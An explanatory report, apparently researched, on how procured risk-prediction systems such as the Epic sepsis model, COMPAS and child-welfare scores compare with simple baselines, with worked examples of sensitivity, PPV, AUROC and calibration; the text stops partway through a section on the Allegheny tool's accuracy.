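# Why procured AI systems underperform published baselines in high-stakes public use

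## What counts as a baseline and as underperformance

Many public services use predictive software to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime, harm a child, defraud a benefit programme or fall seriously ill. Staff use the estimates to decide whom to detain, visit, audit or treat first. Hundreds of US hospitals, for example, use the Epic Sepsis Model for early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76 to 83% its vendor had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

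Whether 63% is a poor result depends partly on what the hospital would have had without the model. That alternative is the baseline, the simple option a system must beat to be worth having.

A procured system is a predictive or decision system that a public body or hospital buys, licenses or commissions from an outside supplier. Most public-sector AI is procured, as Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues note in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), and agencies rely largely on what the vendor tells them when they buy it. The purchase often includes more than a score. For example, Riverside County in California has an agreement with Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS reoffending score, that runs from 2022 to 2026 and covers an assessment instrument, case plans, hosting, maintenance and training. County records show that the purchasing department approved it as a sole-source contract, meaning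 one without competing bids.

### Four kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline uses no information about individuals. One version uses only the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. If the outcome is rare, a rule that predicts it for nobody will usually be right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 11% had a new arrest for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS classified 89% of them correctly, as would a rule that predicted no such arrest for anyone. Random selection is the better version for an agency with a fixed number of inspections. If the agency visits 500 households chosen at random, the share of visits that find what it is looking for will be close to the base rate.

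Current staff practice is harder to measure, but it is often what the buyer most needs to know about. A warning about a patient whom the nurse is already treating adds little, even if it is accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, accounted for this in part of their analysis by requiring predictions to come before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, not just before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. In criminal justice, staff judgement tends to be easy to beat. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which statistical tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did.

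An agency can also have an analyst fit a small formula to its own records, typically a logistic regression, which adds up a few weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The formula has an advantage over an off-the-shelf product because its weights come from the local population. The comparison is still fair if the analyst tests the formula on cases that were not used to fit it, because the agency could have used the formula instead of buying the product.

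The remaining baseline is a public score, one that others have already developed and published. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for a patient's vital signs, needs no computer. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) proposes NEWS as the standard comparator for hospital warning systems because it is free to use, performs well and has fixed cut-offs for moderate and high risk. In the paper's comparison, NEWS did better than two commercial scores and clearly worse than a third.

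A system can beat some of these baselines and fall short of others. Lin and colleagues also had data on 1,954 people on probation, of whom 9% went back to prison or jail. If the probation service could supervise only half of them closely, a random half would contain 50% of those who went back. The half that lay volunteers rated riskiest contained 58%, compared with 74% for the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a commercially published risk questionnaire, and 80% for the researchers' own logistic regression. The questionnaire did much better than chance and untrained people, but worse than a formula that uses much the same information.

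### The measures, in one invented example

A hypothetical agency scores 10,000 people, of whom 300 will have the outcome it cares about, a base rate of 3%. It flags cases that score above a chosen threshold. At that threshold, the system has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Here the system flags 180 of 300 and misses 120. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the system leaves unflagged. That is 88% of 9,700 people, or 8,536, and the system wrongly flags the other 1,164. Staff therefore receive 1,344 flagged cases, of which 180 are true. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true, is 180 divided by 1,344, or about 13%.

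That is a good result compared with random selection, because 1,344 names drawn by lot would include only about 40 true cases. But the same system looks worse than flagging nobody when judged on accuracy. It classifies 8,716 of the 10,000 people correctly, or 87%, while flagging nobody would score 97%. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, though few agencies would consider them so.

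PPV depends heavily on the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With sensitivity at 60% and specificity at 88% throughout, 10,000 people give these results:

| Base rate | True cases caught | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 1,188 | 5% |
| 3% | 180 | 1,164 | 13% |
| 10% | 600 | 1,080 | 36% |
| 30% | 1,800 | 840 | 68% |

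A flag from this system always multiplies the odds of the outcome by five (60% divided by 12%). When the outcome is rare, the odds are still low after a flag, so most flags are wrong.

The formula closely matches results from a real hospital. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems, setting each threshold so that sensitivity was 60%. At Oregon Health & Science University, specificity was 88%, as in the invented agency, but 6.4% of patient encounters involved sepsis. The formula gives a PPV of a little over 25%, and the researchers measured 26%. The table shouldn't be taken too literally, though. Across sites, specificity ranged from 83 to 96%, and the score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37, so a buyer can't assume that either figure from another hospital will apply at their own.

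Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the invented agency raises it, sensitivity might fall to 40% and specificity rise to 95%. Staff would then see 605 flags instead of 1,344, and PPV would rise to about 20%, but the system would miss 180 true cases instead of 120. A vendor can therefore make almost any system look precise by flagging very few people, or sensitive by flagging many.

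The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this problem because it does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a person picked at random from the 300 with the outcome has a higher score than one picked at random from the 9,700 without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan figure of 63% is an AUROC of 0.63. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right.

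That second property is calibration. If a system is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the people it puts at 10% risk will have the outcome. A system can have a good AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British formulas for heart disease risk with nearly identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual cut-off of 20% risk, the better-calibrated formula would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206. Calibration tends to worsen when a model moves from a place where the outcome is common to one where it is rarer.

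None of these numbers shows whether the flags are worth acting on. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, say that no value of AUROC makes a model useful, and recommend adding a measure such as net benefit. Net benefit is the number of true cases caught minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a catch. The system must have a higher net benefit than both flagging everybody and flagging nobody. In the invented agency there are about 6.5 false alarms per catch. If the agency would accept up to nine per catch, the net benefit is 180 minus 1,164/9, or about 51 catches, while flagging everybody gives a large loss. If it would accept only four, the net benefit is 180 minus 291, a loss of 111, and the agency would do better to switch the system off.

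### Three gaps

"Underperforms" can refer to three different comparisons, and evidence for one is often quoted as if it proved another.

The claim gap is the difference between the performance a vendor reports and the performance an independent test finds. The usual test is external validation, which runs the model on data from a place or period that its developers did not use. External validation on the buyer's own population and records is called local validation. The gap depends a good deal on who tests and how. External tests of the first Epic sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so one hospital's result is weak evidence about the next. Part of the spread can come from the outcome label, the recorded event that a model learns or is tested to predict. If the vendor identifies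 sepsis by billing codes and the tester identifies it by clinical signs, the measured performance will differ even when the model's scores are the same. A label may also be only a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of what the agency cares about, such as cost in place of illness.

The baseline gap is the difference in performance between the purchased system and a simple alternative on the same cases with the same outcome label. It doesn't depend on the vendor's claims, so a system may perform exactly as advertised and still do worse than a public score.

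The live gap is the difference between results in a pilot and results in daily use. A pilot may run in silent mode, where the system scores live cases but staff do not see the output. Once staff see the output, they act on it, which changes the outcomes that a later test relies on. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may have prompted clinicians to order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of their definition of sepsis, so some alerts could have been counted as correct because of the orders they prompted. The opposite error is just as possible, because a correct alert that leads to treatment and prevents the emergency is recorded as a false alarm.

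A case may show only one of these gaps. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for its second sepsis model, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92, so there was essentially no claim gap. But PPV was only 13 to 26%, which would disappoint a hospital that had taken the AUROC to mean few false alarms.

Comparisons often find that a system is no better than its baseline, not that it is worse. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a formula with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which by their count uses 137. The systematic review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* likewise found that logistic regression and more complex methods predict reoffending about equally well. Perhaps a few facts are enough to predict such outcomes nearly as well as anyone can.

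However, a tie on accuracy alone shows very little when the outcome is rare, because it can be an artefact of the measure. When Lin and colleagues gave their own model ten more facts about each person, it ranked people by risk better, but its accuracy barely changed. Hardly anyone's risk exceeded 50%, so the best yes-or-no guess was almost always "no".

### Why a tie matters to a public buyer

A purchased system that ties with the baseline gives the buyer no extra accuracy, even though it usually costs more and brings other burdens.

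Wisconsin provides a clear example, although the state's education department built its system rather than buying it. The system estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that it sorts pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those it rated high-risk. Yet adding a pupil's own test scores, absences and disciplinary record to a model that already had facts about the school and district improved the prediction only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing pupils by school and district alone would have done at least as much for graduation rates, without collecting detailed records on each child, and would be easier for parents and teachers to understand. They caution against assuming the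 same of places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

Commercial systems are not hugely expensive, but they charge recurring fees. In El Paso County's *Automated Screening, Assessing, and Case Management System* (2014), a table of bids, Northpointe asked for $17,200 to set up its software and $22,680 a year for 60 users. A later agreement with the California Courts lists $1,500 per user. Both prices include case-management software, so they overstate the cost of the score alone. A local formula isn't free either, because somebody has to fit it, test it and keep it up to date.

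Secrecy is the more serious problem. Kuehnert and colleagues cite open-records requests to 42 US agencies, which showed that governments consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, such as the data behind them or the inputs they used. Outsiders therefore have to guess how the systems work. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) describes an attempt to reconstruct part of COMPAS, in which the score did not appear to depend on age in the way its creator had stated. It also argues that a well-known finding of racial bias in COMPAS rested on a mistaken assumption about how the score treats age. If so, critics as well as courts misunderstood the score because its workings were secret.

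Secrecy also weakens the right to contest a decision. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists possible due process violations and the difficulty of verifying inputs among the problems with secret scores. A defendant whose score rests on age and past convictions can check both and redo the sum. If the formula is secret and the questionnaire is long, no one in court may notice a clerk's typing error.

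## COMPAS and the two-variable formula in criminal justice

COMPAS estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now equivant, developed it in the 1990s and sells it to US courts and corrections agencies. Judges and officials consult the scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole. By early 2018, agencies had used COMPAS on more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

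The core version of COMPAS produces two scores from 1 to 10, one for the risk of any new crime and one for the risk of violent crime. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are deciles, so they give a person's rank in a comparison group. A 7 means that the person was rated riskier than about 60% of that group, not that they have a 70% chance of reoffending.

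### What the 137 questions are for

The US Bureau of Justice Assistance fact sheet *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* describes an assessment with 137 items and an interview of about 60 minutes. The items cover criminal history, family, work, relationships and personality. They include whether the person's parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs.

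Dressel and Farid's main contrast was between their formula's two inputs and COMPAS's 137. equivant called this highly misleading in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It said the risk score has only six inputs, and that the great majority of the 137 items measure "needs", which help staff plan treatment and supervision.

Outside evidence mostly supports the company on this. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, write in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS collects many facts that can change over a person's life, such as drug use, but that relatively few of them affect the overall risk score. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, discusses an equation for the violence score with five inputs: age, age at first arrest, history of violence,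 education and work, and history of noncompliance.

However, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) describes scales that each combine several facts, so a single input such as "history of violence" may draw on answers to several questions. Six therefore probably understates how many facts staff must collect to produce the risk score, though 137 is far too high. Outsiders can't determine the exact number because the company keeps the full calculation secret.

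The correction is also of limited help to the company, because if six inputs produce the score, most of the hour-long interview adds nothing to the prediction. A county that assessed 7,000 people a year at an hour each would need three or four full-time employees just for the interviews. The interviews may still be worthwhile if the needs sections lead to better treatment. Holsinger and colleagues cite studies in which probation officers reduced reoffending by identifying such needs and acting on them. But that is a reason to buy a planning tool, and it needs support from evidence about treatment, not from the accuracy of the risk score.

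### The test in Broward County

Dressel and Farid used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The file contains each person's COMPAS scores, age, sex, charge and criminal record, and whether police arrested them again within two years.

The first part of the study compared COMPAS with people. Dressel and Farid picked 1,000 defendants at random and wrote a short description of each. Participants recruited online each read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They learned after every answer whether they were right. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% correct.

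Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67.0% of the time. COMPAS was right for 65.2% of the same defendants. When a second group of participants also saw each defendant's race, the accuracy of the majority vote hardly changed, at 66.5%. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) reanalysed the data and reports that individual participants averaged 62% accuracy, with a range from 38 to 80%.

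Dartmouth reported that COMPAS and the majority vote agreed on only 69.2% of defendants, despite their similar accuracy. The accuracy and agreement figures together imply that both were right about roughly 51% of defendants and both wrong about 18 or 19%. For the remaining 31%, the prediction depended on which method the court used.

Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression to the seven facts that the participants had seen, and it was 66.6% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) notes that this difference was not statistically significant. A regression on just two facts, age and number of prior convictions, was roughly 67% accurate and had much the same racial bias as COMPAS.

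A two-variable regression has this form, where *p* is the probability of reoffending and ln is the natural logarithm:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × age + *c* × priors

*6.22 Lab*, a teaching exercise that repeats the test, fitted the formula to 5,000 of the Broward defendants and found *a* = 1.079, *b* = −0.049 and *c* = 0.164. Risk falls with age and rises with each prior offence, and one more prior offence raises it as much as being a little over three years younger. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* is the right-hand side of the formula.

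Consider two invented defendants. The first is 22 and has one prior offence:

*z* = 1.079 − 0.049 × 22 + 0.164 × 1 = 0.165, so *p* = 54%

The second is 45 and has three:

*z* = 1.079 − 0.049 × 45 + 0.164 × 3 = −0.634, so *p* = 35%

With a threshold of 50%, the formula predicts that the younger defendant will reoffend and the older one will not. The older defendant would need seven priors to cross the threshold.

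The exercise also counts how often each method was right on those 5,000 people, treating a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Its counts give the following results:

| | COMPAS | Two-variable formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 68% |
| Sensitivity | 61% | 66% |
| Specificity | 69% | 70% |
| PPV | 65% | 67% |

These figures are slightly biased towards the formula because they come from the same people it was fitted to. But it was also 68.3% accurate on 1,000 defendants not used in the fitting. The outcome label differs slightly from Dressel and Farid's because it covers any new offence in the file, not only those within two years. With a sample of 1,000, chance alone can shift measured accuracy by about three percentage points either way. It is therefore safer to conclude that the formula is no worse than COMPAS than that it is better.

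Rudin's group showed that predictions about as accurate as those of COMPAS don't even require arithmetic. They wrote a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules and ran it on the Broward data. The resulting list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

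They also produce a different prediction for the 22-year-old above, who has too few priors to meet any of the rules. A court that switches from COMPAS to a simple public formula would therefore change the predictions for many people, even if the overall error rate stayed the same.

### Where algorithms do better than people

Much of the criticism of Dressel and Farid concerned the participants, not the formula. Holsinger and colleagues argue that the study made the task artificially easy. The participants saw only facts known to predict crime, whereas a judge must pick these out of a thick file of statements and reports. The participants also learned from their mistakes after every case, while judges rarely find out what happened to the people they released.

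Lin and colleagues tested whether these features mattered. They ran new experiments with 645 online participants, who gave a probability for each case instead of a yes or no. Repeating the original conditions gave nearly the original result. Participants were 64% accurate and COMPAS 65%, while a logistic regression the researchers fitted to the same facts reached 68%.

When the researchers withheld feedback, accuracy fell only to 62% in the original task, where 48% of defendants had a new arrest. Withholding feedback made a large difference when participants had to predict arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of defendants had. Participants with feedback reached 83% accuracy by the end of the session, while those without it reached only 60%, compared with 89% for COMPAS. The researchers had repeatedly told everyone the base rate, but participants without feedback still predicted violent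 crime far too often.

Ten extra facts, on matters such as work and drinking, helped the researchers' own model rank people but did little to help the participants. Scientific American reported that members of the earlier study's team contested the new results.

Bansak's objection applies even to the original experiment. A court may want a probability rather than a yes or no, because it might release one person at 30% risk and supervise another at 60%. The share of the 20 participants who voted "yes" was poorly calibrated as a probability because the crowd was overconfident, with too many near-unanimous votes. A logistic regression on the same seven facts was much better calibrated, and a more complex model was slightly better again.

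These results are good evidence against replacing risk scores with unaided judgement, particularly when the outcome is rare. But they offer very little support for choosing COMPAS over the simple formula, because the algorithms that beat people in these studies include the researchers' own logistic regressions, the same kind of model as the two-variable formula. If anything, Lin and Bansak strengthen the case for a formula that a county could fit itself.

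### Was the comparison with COMPAS fair?

The vendor's main technical objection was overfitting. It suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their formula on the same people, which makes any model look better than it is. The objection does not apply to two later models, which kept their accuracy on cases that were not used to build them. Lin and colleagues fitted their regression to 6,214 defendants and tested it on the other 1,000, and the teaching exercise also held back its test cases.

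A stronger objection is that the held-back defendants still came from Broward County in the same two years. The simple formula could therefore be fitted to how age and past offences related to arrest in that county under those police, while COMPAS could not. A product can be used far from where it was developed. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that Northpointe built its separate pretrial scale from data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, most of whom had been under supervision after their release.

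Broward County's defendants appear to differ from the vendor's comparison group. If they resembled it, about 10% would fall in each decile, but in the file, 20% have a score of 1 and only 5% have a score of 10.

None of these studies tested in Broward a two-variable formula that had been fitted elsewhere, so they can't show whether such a formula would work better or worse than COMPAS in a new place. They do show that Broward already had the records to build something as accurate as COMPAS, and could have used it instead. That would be less true of a small county with few cases or with nobody to analyse them.

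One comparison partly avoids the problem because Lin's participants who received no feedback could not learn from Broward cases, apart from being told the base rate. They still came within three points of COMPAS on general reoffending. It seems that anyone who knows that young people with long records are more likely to be arrested could have achieved most of what COMPAS did on that task.

The vendor also argued that equal accuracy confirms the quality of COMPAS, since the product meets an accepted standard of 0.70 AUROC. But the pooled online participants scored 0.709 in Bansak's analysis. Since a crowd of amateurs can meet the standard, a county can't use it to judge whether a product is worth paying for.

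#### Arrests are not crimes

All of these tests count a new arrest as a new offence. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police arrest some people who have done nothing wrong. In *Fairness Deconstructed*, Movva (2021) argues that research on fair algorithms often neglects such problems with the underlying crime data. The problem also varies by race. Dressel and Farid noted that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences.

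The tie between COMPAS and the formula still holds, since both were tested against the same outcome label, but it applies only to predicting arrests. Using arrests as the label might even inflate the simple formula's accuracy. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, residents there will have more past arrests and more future ones, and a formula that relies on criminal records will score well partly by predicting where police go. COMPAS also uses criminal history, so it would benefit to some extent too. It is impossible to tell from the Broward data which of them would better predict actual crime.

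#### Errors in the public file

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in the two-year files that most researchers use. ProPublica left out people who had not reoffended if it had followed them for less than two years, because they could still reoffend within that period. It did not apply the same cut-off to people who had reoffended, so the files contain too many reoffenders.

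The error has little effect on sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups. It has a much larger effect on PPV and on any comparison with the base rate. If the true share of reoffenders were 36%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed as in the table above, COMPAS would be 66% accurate and the two-variable formula 69%, leaving the gap between them about the same. But the PPV of COMPAS would fall from 65% to 52%. A rule that predicted no reoffending for anyone would be 64% accurate, up from 52%, so both methods would have a smaller advantage over it, and COMPAS would barely beat it.

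Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, criticise the wider habit of using this dataset as a benchmark without regard to how criminal justice works. A simpler reason for caution is that Dressel and Farid, the COMPAS half of Lin's study, the rule list and the teaching exercise all use data on the same 7,214 people. Their agreement shows that the calculation is right, but it doesn't amount to four independent findings about COMPAS.

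### Evidence from other places

Studies elsewhere confirm that COMPAS predicts better than chance. The *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, by the state's criminal justice agency (DCJS), found an AUROC of 0.71 for rearrest. All 57 probation departments outside New York City used the system it studied. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a thesis that draws on Wisconsin corrections data, concluded that COMPAS was valid "on a general level". It also found that risk levels may not correspond to sentence lengths, which suggests that judges often depart from those levels.

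Neither result shows whether COMPAS outperforms a simple formula based on age and prior convictions. Such a formula could have scored higher or lower than COMPAS's AUROC of 0.71, or matched it, and New York would have needed to test one on the same probationers to find out.

Lin and colleagues made such a comparison outside Florida, although for a different commercial product. They had Level of Service Inventory–Revised scores for 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state, 29% of whom were arrested again. The half that the questionnaire rated riskiest included 62% of those later arrested, compared with 66% for the researchers' own regression and 57% for participants' predictions. The sample is small, but the three methods rank in the same order as in the larger probation sample described earlier.

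That regression used the questionnaire's own ten section scores, so the weakness may have been in how the standard scoring weighted the answers for that population rather than in the questions. An agency that already owns a questionnaire could keep it and refit the weights to local outcomes. Researchers can't test this for COMPAS with the Broward file, because it contains the final scores but not the answers to the full questionnaire.

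Agencies that can't fit their own model could use the Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation created for pretrial release decisions. As The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* describes, it uses existing records instead of a questionnaire. This avoids the cost of interviews, but its weights also come from elsewhere, so a county would still need to check it against its own cases.

A risk assessment tool can do worse than tie with a simple baseline. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) examined the questionnaire that police in Greater Manchester used to grade domestic abuse cases. The questionnaire was a standard police protocol, not a commercial algorithm. Its predictions were less accurate than those of a classifier that used only the base rate and so made the same prediction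 for every case.

Low accuracy alone would be excusable here, since missed violence matters most and police may reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one serious assault. But among the cases the protocol graded as lower risk, about the same share ended in violence as under the base-rate rule, so a low grade gave victims little reassurance.

Grogger and colleagues then fitted machine-learning models to the same questionnaire answers, treating a missed case as worse than a false alarm, and got better predictions. Models that used two years of criminal records did better still, and adding the questionnaire answers to the records improved predictions very little. They suggest that police use the records to prioritise incoming calls, and develop a more sensitive questionnaire to identify the remaining false alarms.

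## Child welfare risk scores in Illinois, Allegheny County and England

Nearly half of the Broward defendants had a new arrest within two years, so COMPAS and its rivals were predicting a common event. Child welfare agencies most want to predict the death or serious injury of a child at home, which is very rare. Illinois bought a score designed to predict this outcome directly. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, instead commissioned one that predicts more common events.

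### Illinois and Rapid Safety Feedback

Rapid Safety Feedback began in Hillsborough County, Florida, where nine children died from maltreatment between 2009 and 2011. Eckerd, a nonprofit that runs child welfare services, took over the county's system in 2012. Lindert (2016), a senior director at Eckerd, described the method in testimony to a US House subcommittee. Staff studied the nine deaths and about 1,500 open cases, and found that the fatal cases shared several features, such as a child under three, a parent's partner in the home and a history of substance abuse. Mindshare Technology, Eckerd's for-profit partner, built a model that searched new records each day for similar cases. Reviewers then read the flagged files and coached caseworkers where they found gaps, for example in a safety plan.

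The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used a version that gave children a score from 1 to 100 after an abuse allegation. The programme cost $366,000, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Chronicle of Social Change reported that George Sheldon, then the department's director, awarded the contract without competing bids. Sheldon had previously worked closely with Eckerd in Florida, according to a newspaper story quoted in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017).

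In December 2017 a new director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The Chicago Tribune had found that more than 4,100 children had a score presented as a 90% or greater probability of death or injury, including 369 with a score of 100%. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'* recounts that the system had nevertheless not flagged Semaj Crosby or Itachi Boyle, two children under two who died after several allegations of maltreatment.

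#### Why the 90% scores could not be right

DCFS had publicly described the score as a rating of risk over the next two years, according to Sunshine State News' *Illinois dumps George Sheldon's Eckerd Kids failed predictive analytics program*. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, at least 3,690 of them should have died or been seriously injured within those two years.

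The real number must have been far smaller. *Yet another problem at DCFS* (Miller, 2017) quotes a count of 15 children who died of abuse or neglect from 2012 to 2016 in homes receiving the state's "intact family" services, which support families while the children stay at home. That count excludes injuries and all other families, so it only gives a sense of scale. A better guide comes from Allegheny's records, where the developers of the county's tool put the average chance of a death or near-death from maltreatment at 0.1% per child reported to the hotline (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2017).

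Eckerd says it analysed more than 150,000 Illinois cases. At Allegheny's rate, about 150 of them would involve a death or near-death. Even if all 150 were among the 4,100 children with the highest scores, the average risk in that group would be 3.7%, not 90%.

Illinois may have counted a wider range of injuries, but a total of 3,690 cases would require a base rate of about 2.5%, 25 times Allegheny's. The system would also have to put every one of those cases in the top group.

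A flag would have to multiply the odds by about 9,000 to raise a 0.1% chance to 90%. In the invented agency, a flag multiplied them by five. A system that reached 90% and caught half of the 150 cases would flag 83 children, 75 of them correctly. Even a system that caught all 150 could flag only 167 children if 90% of its flags were to be correct.

This doesn't show that the score ranked children badly. If the top 4,100 had included half of the 150 cases, a flagged child would have been about 18 times as likely as the average child to die or nearly die. That would be an impressive ranking, even though 98% of the flags would be wrong and 75 children would be missed. The two missed deaths therefore don't show whether the score was useful. Judging that would require a count of how many of the children who came to serious harm had high scores, and no such count appears to be public.

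#### Eckerd's reply

Eckerd Connects, as the nonprofit was by then called, defended the model. It said a score showed how closely a case matched past cases of death and severe harm, not the chance that such harm would follow. It said it had corrected the wording on the Illinois portal, which it called confusing. It also pointed out that 4,100 cases were less than 3% of those it had analysed.

The state had told the public that the scores measured risk. If they measured only resemblance, the arithmetic above is no objection to them, but a caseworker who saw a 90 could not have known what risk it implied.

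Eckerd also blamed the data, and said that DCFS had acknowledged multiple errors. There is good evidence for this. The Tribune found data entry errors in two of the fatal cases, and investigations of many children were not linked to cases involving their siblings or other adults in the home. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* adds that regulations required the department to erase reports it had judged unfounded, and that alerts that should have gone to supervisors went to front-line caseworkers with no training in the system.

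Better records might well have raised the scores of the two children who died, but they could not have made thousands of 90% probabilities correct. A local validation on old Illinois cases could also have revealed the condition of the records before any caseworker received an alert.

#### What was known before the purchase

No accuracy figure for Rapid Safety Feedback appears to have been public when Illinois bought it. Lindert testified while Eckerd was preparing to introduce the system in Illinois and four other states, but the testimony includes no sensitivity, PPV or AUROC. In December 2016, Morisy asked DCFS for any validation studies, and the department sent a response letter and two contracts (*Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, 2016). When Allegheny's developers looked for a comparison in 2017, they found "very limited" information about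 the performance of Eckerd's model.

Eckerd's main evidence was that no child in the population it served in Hillsborough had died of maltreatment in the three years after the programme started. This is weak evidence for the score, because Eckerd took over because of an unprecedented cluster of deaths, and deaths would probably have fallen after such a cluster anyway. Eckerd also changed how caseworkers planned for safety and how supervisors reviewed their work, so any improvement may have come from those changes. Lindert said that an independent evaluation was under way.

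*Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022) later found no benefit. Among children in one statewide programme whom the algorithm had rated high-risk, it compared those whose cases received the extra review and coaching with those who received the usual service. The odds ratio for severe maltreatment within 12 months was 1.05, where 1 means no effect and anything higher means more harm. Because the study tested the whole process, the problem could be the coaching rather than the score. The researchers also suggest that maltreatment months later may be too distant an outcome for a better investigation to influence.

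Illinois had no published baseline either, but an analyst could have built a simple one from Eckerd's list of features that the Hillsborough deaths had in common. The analyst could have counted how many of those features each Illinois child had, then checked whether Mindshare's model identified more of the past deaths and injuries than the count did.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County asked for proposals in 2014 and chose a team of academics led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The tool is a procured system because outsiders built it under contract, but the county published the method, the list of variables and the test results, and it offers the weights on request.

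Allegheny County's tool went live in August 2016. When somebody reports a concern about a child, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator, unless the allegation is so serious that the law requires an investigation. From 2010 to 2016, staff closed 52% of the reports left to their discretion without investigating. The tool searches county records on everyone named in the call, including past reports, jail bookings, benefits and mental health treatment, and produces a score from 1 to 20. A score of 20 puts a child in the riskiest 5%.

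The developers decided not to predict deaths because, in almost five years of records, they found only 21 children who had been killed or critically injured more than 50 days after a call about them, too few to build a model on. Instead, they built two models to predict more common events. One predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years if staff investigate, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again within two years if staff don't investigate. About 13% of the children whom staff investigated entered foster care, and 53% of those whom staff did not investigate were reported again.

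This solves the problem of rarity, but both outcome labels are proxies for harm, and foster care placement is partly the agency's own decision. A model trained on foster care placements may learn to predict which families the agency tends to separate rather than which children are in danger.

The developers recognised that the score might only reflect the agency's habits, so they compared it with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Of the children who had ever scored 20, 3.1% had been to the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.2% of those who had never scored above 1. For accidental falls, the difference was much smaller, 5.3% against 3.8%. If the score had only reflected the agency's habits, the difference should not have been so much larger for assaults than for falls. The hospital records are fairly good evidence that the score also reflects danger to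 the child.

#### Measured accuracy

The developers fitted the models to 70% of their records and tested them on the rest. Without race as an input, the AUROC was 0.76 for foster care and 0.72 for a new report, similar to the 0.71 that New York found for COMPAS.

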